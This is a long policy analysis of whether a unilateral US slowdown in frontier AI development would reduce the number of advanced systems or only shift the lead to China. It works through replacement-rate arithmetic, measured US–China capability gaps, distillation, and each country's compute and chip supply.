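# Does a Slowdown by One Country Reduce the Number of Advanced AI Systems, or Only Change Who Controls Them?

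## What would it mean for a slowdown to change only who builds?

A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. As of late 2026, American companies build the most capable ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power (compute), which comes mostly from specialized chips. In a unilateral slowdown, one country chooses to develop AI more slowly than it could, without a matching commitment from any other country. Supporters want to give safety work time to catch up with what the models can do. The usual objection is that the country would gain nothing, because somebody else would build the same systems.

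Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official in AI talks with China, gave the best-known version of the objection on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). He added the same day that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Five days later President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that "China will overlap us" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The position had changed little by November. The two governments had set up a dialogue on testing models and reporting serious incidents, but it included no commitment to slow development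 (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Other analysts think the United States could slow down alone. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than most people assume, and that the US could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

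These two claims are partly about different quantities. Bessent predicts that China will carry on. If it carries on exactly as it would have anyway, a US pause does leave the world with fewer frontier systems, but the best ones are more likely to be in what Washington considers the wrong hands. Bessent told a House committee in mid-September that "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Evidence that China would not replace the missing American systems would therefore not address his concern, but evidence that the US would keep its lead might.

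### Forms a slowdown can take

A pause is the most extreme form of slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of draft proposals from a forecasting group, includes a mandatory temporary pause that covers companies' internal models as well as their public ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training. Some progress would still continue. Companies could generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run the old models more cheaply.

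Limits on inputs slow AI development without stopping it. In one version from AI Futures Project, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. In another, companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's modeling suggests that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the compute quotas at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a restriction that would apply only after automated AI research crosses a preset risk threshold.

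"Pacing" is the 2026 term for running frontier research below full speed without stopping it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, gives the example of capping the compute that companies spend on research, and stresses that companies would keep deploying AI in the meantime. AI Futures Project defines pacing by its result, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction. A country can control when a capability appears within its own borders without controlling when it first appears in the world.

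Under a release delay, companies build at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model to the public, usually to test it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. US regulation is nonetheless heading this way, according to ChinaTalk.

"Slowdown" has no agreed meaning. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that the industry has yet to agree whether paced development means staying under a capability threshold, limiting compute, or dividing resources differently between research and deployment. A claim that a slowdown would or would not work is hard to assess until its author specifies which kind.

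### Four meanings of "fewer systems"

The simplest measure is the number of systems that developers everywhere have built by some date. The date matters because a pause that lasts through 2027 lowers the count at the end of 2027 but may leave the count at the end of 2030 about the same as it would have been without the pause.

Another measure is the threshold date, when a system of a given capability first exists anywhere. Most people worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can run a major cyberattack without help, care about this date. The first system to reach the threshold sets the date, however many follow. It is hard to observe. ChinaTalk points out that the research group Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months. A release delay would push back the date outsiders record but not the actual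 date, at least for the model being held back.

Another measure is the number of independent controllers, meaning separate companies or governments that can decide what a frontier system does. In *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names the two main risks from AI as humans losing control of it and too much power ending up with one person or company. A slowdown could reduce the first risk but increase the second if it left one builder in the lead. The number of controllers can also change independently of the number of systems. One company may train a dozen models and remain one controller. A company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) adds an unknown number of controllers without any new training, because anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July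 2026.

The fourth measure, and the one officials use in their statements, is who leads. The lead here is how many months earlier the leading country reached a capability than the follower did. By Epoch AI's figure, which ChinaTalk uses, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported by Business Today, instead compared model performance and found that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Both findings can be true, since a small difference in score may represent months of work. The gap in compute is far larger, about nine to one on Parrack's estimate.

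### The replacement rate

The question of whether others would build what one country gives up can be put as a single number. Let *n* be the number of systems that the slowing country gives up by some date. The replacement rate, *r*, is the change in the number built elsewhere *because of* the slowdown, divided by *n*. Others then build *rn* more systems than they would have, the slowing country builds *n* fewer, and the sum is

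change in total = −*n*(1 − *r*).

If *r* = 1, other countries build everything the leader gives up and the total stays the same, which is the strict version of the claim that a slowdown only changes who builds. If *r* = 0, the others carry on as before and the total falls by the full amount the leader gives up. If *r* is negative, the others build fewer too, perhaps because they had been copying the leader or decide to follow its example. *r* could also be above 1, in which case the others build more than the leader gives up and the total rises.

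A rival's system counts as a replacement only if the rival built it because of the slowdown, and it is easy to miscount systems the rival would have built anyway. China produced 30 notable AI models in 2025, up from 15 the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). Suppose a slowdown had led the United States to build 25 fewer models that year. An observer who compared China's two totals would have counted 15 additional Chinese models against 25 missing American ones and calculated a replacement rate of 0.6. But China added those 15 models while the American count was also growing. If China had still built 30 models under a US slowdown, the true rate would have been zero.

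Estimating *r* therefore means estimating what rivals would have done without the slowdown, which nobody can observe. The value of *r* also depends on when it is measured. A rival that needs two years to raise money and find chips may have replaced nothing after one year but a good deal after three.

Counting "frontier" systems can also mislead, because the term is relative. If the leader stops, the frontier stops advancing, and models that would have been second-rank become frontier models once they catch up. The count would then show the rival building more frontier systems even if its plans had not changed. It is safer here to count the systems that reach a fixed level of capability.

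Business Today reports that Stanford's index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. "Notable" is much looser than "frontier", and the example leaves out every other country, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic rather than forecast anything. Suppose the United States gives up half of its 50 models.

| | US models | Chinese models | Total | China's share |
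|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 50 | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |
| *r* = 1 | 25 | 55 | 80 | 69% |
| *r* = 0 | 25 | 30 | 55 | 55% |
| *r* = −0.2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

With full replacement, the total stays at 80 and China's share nearly doubles. At *r* = 0, China builds no extra models and the total drops by 25, but China's share still rises from 37.5% to about 55% because the American part shrinks. That result is consistent with both the claim that the slowdown worked and the claim that it gave China the lead. Even at *r* = −0.2, where China builds five fewer models than it would have, the two countries end up level. China's share would stay at 37.5% only if *r* were −0.6, meaning that China also cut its output by half.

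A country's share of models is a crude measure of its control, since twenty-five strong models may matter more than thirty weak ones. The table also doesn't show the number of controllers, which depends on how many companies built each country's models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. A national slowdown might therefore remove several controllers if some companies stop building frontier models, or none if they all continue but build fewer.

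### Why a threshold date may only move

A dangerous capability can still arrive when the replacement rate is low. Suppose that at full speed the leader would reach a capability in month 12, and the follower, seven months behind, would reach it in month 19. By month 24 there would be two such systems. If the leader instead stops for good in month 0 and the follower does not react, there is only one by month 24. Nobody replaced the system the leader gave up, so *r* = 0. But the capability still arrives, in month 19 instead of month 12, and the follower has it first.

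If the follower keeps its own schedule, the delay equals the leader's pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. With a seven-month lead, a three-month pause delays the threshold date by three months, and the leader still gets there first. A three-year pause, like any pause longer than the lead, delays it by only seven months, because the follower would then get there first.

A slowdown by the leader may also slow the follower. Chinese developers move faster because American developers are ahead of them, partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they would lose some of that speed if the Americans stopped advancing. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without this help. If that is about right, the delay in the example could grow from seven months toward thirteen or fourteen for more distant capabilities,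 where Chinese developers would have no finished American model to learn from.

The value of a seven-month delay depends on how people use it. Seven months may be enough to fix a known security flaw, but it is less clearly enough to solve a research problem that nobody knows how to solve. The same delay can also change whether one system or none has been built by the end of the year, so the number of systems built and the date the threshold is reached need to be considered separately, even though both are part of the same slowdown.

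### Where people stand

The Trump administration holds that the government should not slow AI at all, because the lead over China matters more than anything a slowdown could bring. Speaker Johnson largely agrees. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, also opposes a slowdown, but mainly because he thinks the risks are overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, differs slightly. He said the companies were free to slow down by themselves if their models frightened them, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

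Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the US and other democracies to slow down, but only as far as their lead over China allows. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft to widen that lead and allow more time for a slowdown, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), by the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands, also argues that the US can slow down without losing its lead, but adds that Washington would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

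Several analysts go further and think the downsides of a slowdown by the United States alone would be acceptable. Parrack bases this on the American advantage in compute. AI Futures Project expects slower American development to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal, though it would still prefer an international arrangement. An international-relations scholar makes a similar argument in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). *America First*, a newsletter essay, identifies a tension in the official case, because if Chinese progress comes largely from copying American models, it is unclear how China would overtake a United States that had slowed down. Its author calls this speculation and asks for someone to measure how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

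The best-known campaigners for a pause mostly reject a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal is not for one's own country to stop alone and fall behind. The researcher David Krueger describes a sequence of conditional pauses, agreed first by company leaders, then by the US and China, then internationally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, asks only for the two governments to discuss what kind of threat would justify pacing. It interprets Bessent's refusal as based on the premise that China would not take part, and thinks China's willingness might or might not change the answer.

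## How much does other countries' progress depend on the leader's?

Whether the replacement rate is negative depends largely on how much Chinese developers gain from American developers being ahead. To estimate that gain, analysts measure how far behind China is, work out how far behind they would expect it to be given its shortage of chips, and try to explain the difference.

### How far behind Chinese models are

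Epoch AI's average gap of seven months comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. Epoch AI reports that since 2023 the gap has ranged from four to 14 months and American companies have built every model at the frontier.

Stanford's gap of 2.7% comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464, according to The Next Web. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. According to Epoch AI's essay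 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini by the same margin, even though the mini models did quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

Other percentage estimates of the gap have changed sharply within months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. Yet in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of benchmarks, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes this to stronger American releases and, in part, to a change in how Artificial Analysis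 computes the index. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Measured in months, the gap was therefore close to its average since 2023.

Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used preliminary scores to calculate how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier when Moonshot announced it in July 2026.

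| Index | Question | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | How long ago did US models score the same? | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | The same, using fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | How long ago did US models score the same? | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | The same, using fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | How long after its launch will a Chinese model match Claude Mythos Preview? | 8.7–14.4 |

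Artificial Analysis gave 58% of the weight in its score to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an American model released seven months earlier. The lag in the last row is a forecast, and it is longer because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, was well ahead of any model Kimi K3 could match.

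Some widely quoted gaps compare different groups of models. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute looked only at cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI also publishes a gap of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight and closed models from any country.

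Dating models by their public release also understates the lead. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, because there is evidence that Chinese labs release theirs with less delay. With that adjustment, the lead is perhaps eight or nine months.

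### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to face less wind. Its best-documented form is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

Distillation saves a follower a lot of computation. Frontier developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This is part of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes estimates that put post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 5% in early 2024 and a projected 55% by late 2026. A finished model's answers show the skills it gained from those attempts, so a follower can train on the answers without repeating the attempts.

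The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. DeepSeek controlled both models, so the result shows what distillation can do under good conditions, not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

The gains also depend on the size of the model being trained. Epoch AI compares several versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The Qwen2.5 version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower that is short of chips therefore can't reach the frontier by distilling R1's outputs into a tiny model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that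 the result also depends partly on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much compute it has for training.

American companies disclosed in 2026 how much of this they had detected. Early that year, Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on coding, according to ChinaTalk. In September, Anthropic reported that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone had exchanged over 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

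These counts come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Message counts are also weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but describes the impact of the operations in Anthropic's first disclosure as very mixed. It adds that most distillation involves using a model to clean and refine data the developer already has.

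A follower also saves money by knowing which techniques work. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several other labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had released only limited information. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that such imitation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new technique immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have to find out a great deal for themselves.

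Training material also gets cheaper with time. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and for "environments", simulated tasks in which a model can practice. Vendors often sell the same material to more customers months later for far less. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical labs, one of which waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price, and spends the savings on something else. According to Qian, Chinese labs buy specialized training data because China's own industry for it is at a very early stage. If American labs slowed down and ordered less new material, there would presumably be less of it to buy cheaply later.

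The movement of people probably matters less. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as US labs and have less compute for trying out ideas. Ideas also spread through published research and conversations between researchers, though in both directions.

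ChinaTalk also counts the theft of research secrets or model weights as drafting, but doesn't estimate how many months it might save a follower. Unlike everything above, stolen weights would give the thief a finished model that could run immediately, without any training. One theft could erase the lead for that model, whereas distillation only shortens the time a follower needs.

### How many months drafting is worth

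The most detailed estimate, which ChinaTalk explains, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the US about 13 months ahead. IFP then uses the scarce experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's, to estimate that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a US lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

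A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same number of months, each is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like having four times as many chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes the estimate.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio for the two countries' total compute would give a lead of about ten months on the same scale, and drafting would have to explain only three or four of them. ChinaTalk's own adjustments create a similar difficulty. If unreleased models make the real lead nine months, it is only four months short of 13, yet ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of drafting together are worth a bit more than 6.5 months. The nine-month lead and the drafting estimate can both be right only if American advantages in compute and elsewhere would give a lead of more than 15 months without drafting.

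Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that it could almost double without distillation. That would mean distillation shortens the gap by a little under three to six months. Khan and IFP agree more closely on the share of the gap that distillation closes, around half, than on the number of months.

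An Epoch AI essay considers whether labs could overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, or training on other labs' outputs (distillation). Inventing better methods probably favors labs with more compute, since they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Copying helps both sides. Only distillation clearly favors labs with less compute, and the author's "weak" guess is that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. IFP's factor of four is consistent with that, though both estimates rely on patchy evidence. The savings are also much larger on narrow benchmarks than across a wide range of tasks.

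### Progress that China makes on its own

Chinese labs have also invented methods that other developers use. Epoch AI's essay highlights two from DeepSeek, MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Brookings says distillation only partly explains Chinese performance, and points to technical reports whose innovations American AI leaders have recognized. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model is that the company is very good at what it does and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

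Chinese labs also build on one another's work. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek technique that saves computation by processing only the most relevant parts of a long text. A US slowdown would leave this kind of exchange in place. ChinaTalk objects that Chinese innovations also reach American labs and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. That is a reason to doubt that China could outpace a United States working at full speed, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress would stop without American models.

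Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence against the view that Chinese models are mere copies. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked first on a leaderboard for building web pages. A model that only imitated another would not usually outperform it. But a lab can distill an American model and then apply its own reinforcement learning, and the result can beat the American model on particular tasks while still owing much of its ability to it. Moonshot also chose the benchmarks, and scaling01 notes that they included no serious mathematics tests and none on safety-relevant subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

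Some companies depend on the leader more than others. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese labs distill because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It supported this by noting that Anthropic had not accused any lab inside a large technology company of distilling. Anthropic's September disclosure about Alibaba weakens that argument, since Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in China.

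ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but said distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the frontier and would make it hard to surpass it. Hindustan Times points out that ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. Zhang's admission suggests that distillation helps a good deal in the short run. It also suggests that losing access to American models could push other Chinese companies to build what they now copy, which would slow them for a time and perhaps make them less dependent afterward.

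### What the 2026 countermeasures can tell us

In the autumn of 2026, American companies tried to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% drop in the data harvested, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk. The measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic expects that the measures may not work for long.

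A follower that loses 90% of its data may lose less than 90% of what it would have learned. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, still more than enough to distill R1, but a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion. Matching a current frontier model takes far more data than a small experiment does, so even a 90% cut may hurt. Chinese labs also keep whatever data they collected before the cutoff.

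If distillation matters as much as IFP and Khan think, the gap should widen over the following months. Tom's Hardware says it might grow to nine months and cites a report that DeepSeek is dealing with the new restrictions. But the US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. So a wider gap in 2027 would not show how much of the change came from distillation and how much from compute.

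### A simple model of leader and follower

A small model makes it easier to see how drafting would alter the effect of a slowdown. The numbers here are an illustration, not a calibration. Measure capability in months of the leader's progress at full speed, so that the leader normally moves at a speed of 1. The follower's speed is

speed = *s* + *k* × lead,

where *s* is the speed it could manage alone and *k* is the extra speed it gets from each month of the leader's lead. Let *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5/7, or about 0.07. When the follower is seven months behind, it moves at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. That matches the leader's speed, so the lead stays at seven months. If the lead grew, the follower would have more to learn from and would speed up.

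Now suppose the leader slows to 0.75. The follower is still moving at 1 and begins to catch up, but as it gets closer it has less to learn from and slows down as well. The lead settles where the two speeds are equal:

0.5 + (0.5/7) × lead = 0.75, so lead = 3.5.

Half of this adjustment takes about ten months, and after two years the lead is still a little over four months. The 3.5 months are measured at full speed, so a leader moving at 0.75 of full speed needs 4.7 calendar months to make the same progress.

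| Leader's speed | Lead in the long run | Follower's speed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 months | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | shrinks toward zero | 0.5 |
| 0 | none; the follower passes after about 10 months | 0.5 |

A leader that stops loses first place after about ten months, compared with seven if the follower had kept its full speed. The follower then continues at a speed of 0.5, since it has nobody left to learn from. If each country's output of systems rose and fell with its speed, the replacement rate for the slowdown to 0.75 would start near zero and end at −1, because the follower's output would eventually fall by as much as the leader's. For a complete stop, it would end at −0.5.

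The anti-distillation measures would reduce *k*. If *k* halved and *s* stayed the same, the lead at full speed would grow to 14 months, and a slowdown to 0.75 would leave the leader seven months ahead. But the follower would also take twice as long to adjust to any change in the leader's speed.

The most doubtful assumption is that China on its own would move at half the leader's speed forever. IFP estimates that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation, which suggests that the gap would stay at 13 months if China's compute kept growing as fast as America's. China would then match the leader's speed on its own, and learning from the leader would narrow the gap without making China permanently faster.

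A second version of the model can represent this by assuming that drafting always closes half the distance between what China could do alone and what American models can do. When both countries move at full speed, China stays 6.5 months behind. If the United States slows to 0.75 of full speed, China moves at 0.875, and the American lead shrinks steadily until it disappears after a little more than four years. If the United States stops, China moves at half speed for 13 months, catches up, and then returns to full speed.

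The two versions give very different threshold dates. In the earlier example, the leader stops 12 months short of a capability, and a follower that keeps its own schedule reaches it in month 19. The follower reaches it in about month 34 in the first version and in month 25 in the second. Drafting delays the capability in both, but the length of the delay depends on how fast China could go alone, which existing estimates of distillation don't measure.

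Both versions simplify in several ways. They treat a country as one developer, although Chinese companies depend on American models to different degrees. They assume that drafting responds at once, although a new training run takes months and data collected earlier remains useful. They also assume that the follower can learn from the leader's best model even if the leader has not released it. Finally, they hold the speeds constant, though AI may increasingly speed up AI research. Epoch AI expects this to favor whoever can run more of the best models. CNAS, a Washington think tank, is concerned that what Chinese labs learn from each generation of American models could help them start using AI to speed up their own research (CNAS, 2026). It notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

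The models also assume that learning goes only one way. American developers can download Chinese open-weight models, study them and train on their outputs. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs in the same way. Learning from Chinese models makes little difference while American models are well ahead, but it could matter much more after a long pause. An American company that resumed work could then use the leading Chinese models to catch up, provided Chinese companies were still publishing their best weights.

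## Do other countries have the means to build what the leader gives up?

Chinese companies are already trying to build the best models they can, so most of their chips, money and researchers are in use. China could replace systems that the United States gave up only if the slowdown brought it extra resources or led it to use its existing ones differently.

### How much compute each country has

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3.5:1 to 50:1, mostly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, counting chips for research, training and serving customers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* counts advanced chips in 2024 and gives the United States 75% and China 15%.

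| US advantage | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Advanced chips in each country, 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| 6.4 to 1 | Each country's total compute, 2025 | RAND |
| 9 to 1 | Each country's AI compute, October 2026 | Parrack |
| 16 to 1 | Compute of the top labs, including what they rent abroad | IFP |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
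| 50 to 1 | New AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours |

The 16-to-1 figure for the top labs is consistent with nine to one for the countries if the top American labs hold almost twice as large a share of their country's compute as the top Chinese labs do. (80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 for the countries themselves, but that is probably a loose description of the same estimate.) The 16-to-1 figure is harder to reconcile with Parrack's 3.5 to 1. Both can be right only if there are four or five leading American labs for each leading Chinese one, or if Parrack means a Chinese company with far more chips than its domestic rivals.

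A country with much less compute can still build one very good model. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many products at once. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China's compute shortage therefore limits how many companies can work at the frontier and how many models they can train at once.

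CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips in one lab, not national totals. According to the paper, China could match a training cluster of about 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's in Memphis, and possibly one of 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, however, a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

RAND's argument is mainly about how many systems get built, while CSIS's is about when a country reaches a dangerous capability. China might reach one sooner and still build fewer systems overall. In a scenario from 2025, AI Futures Project imagined China putting two-thirds of its compute into one national project, which would bring that project fairly close to the leading American company but leave much less compute for every other Chinese developer.

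### Where China's chips come from

Chinese chips made up 41% of China's own market in 2025, and about half of those were Huawei's, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026). Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, planned 500,000. The main obstacle is manufacturing. Export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they use older machines and repeat the printing several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. The manufacturers want to raise their output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years.

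China would need more memory as well as more wafers. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Chinese chips are also less powerful, so counting chips overstates how much computing power China produces. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips can theoretically do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT.

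Training models on Chinese chips is harder than using the chips to serve customers. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek and Zhipu have since worked with Huawei on better systems. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether these systems can sustain long training runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The AI Futures Project expected significant Chinese production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the US and its allies strictly controlled chipmaking equipment.

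China fills much of the gap with American chips. In January 2026 the US government began to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off, to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that were just weak enough to escape the export rules. Smugglers also supply chips. One network smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth, and Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries sent China $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers.

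But the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, is renting chips in other countries, which US rules long allowed. ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто* reports that ByteDance has used a cluster in Norway and plans to have 960 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Before the US restricted such rentals, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

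### What happened when Washington restricted rentals

Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, has required a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips that a foreign data center already owns, if the owner starts using them this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 330 newer ones, which is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission.

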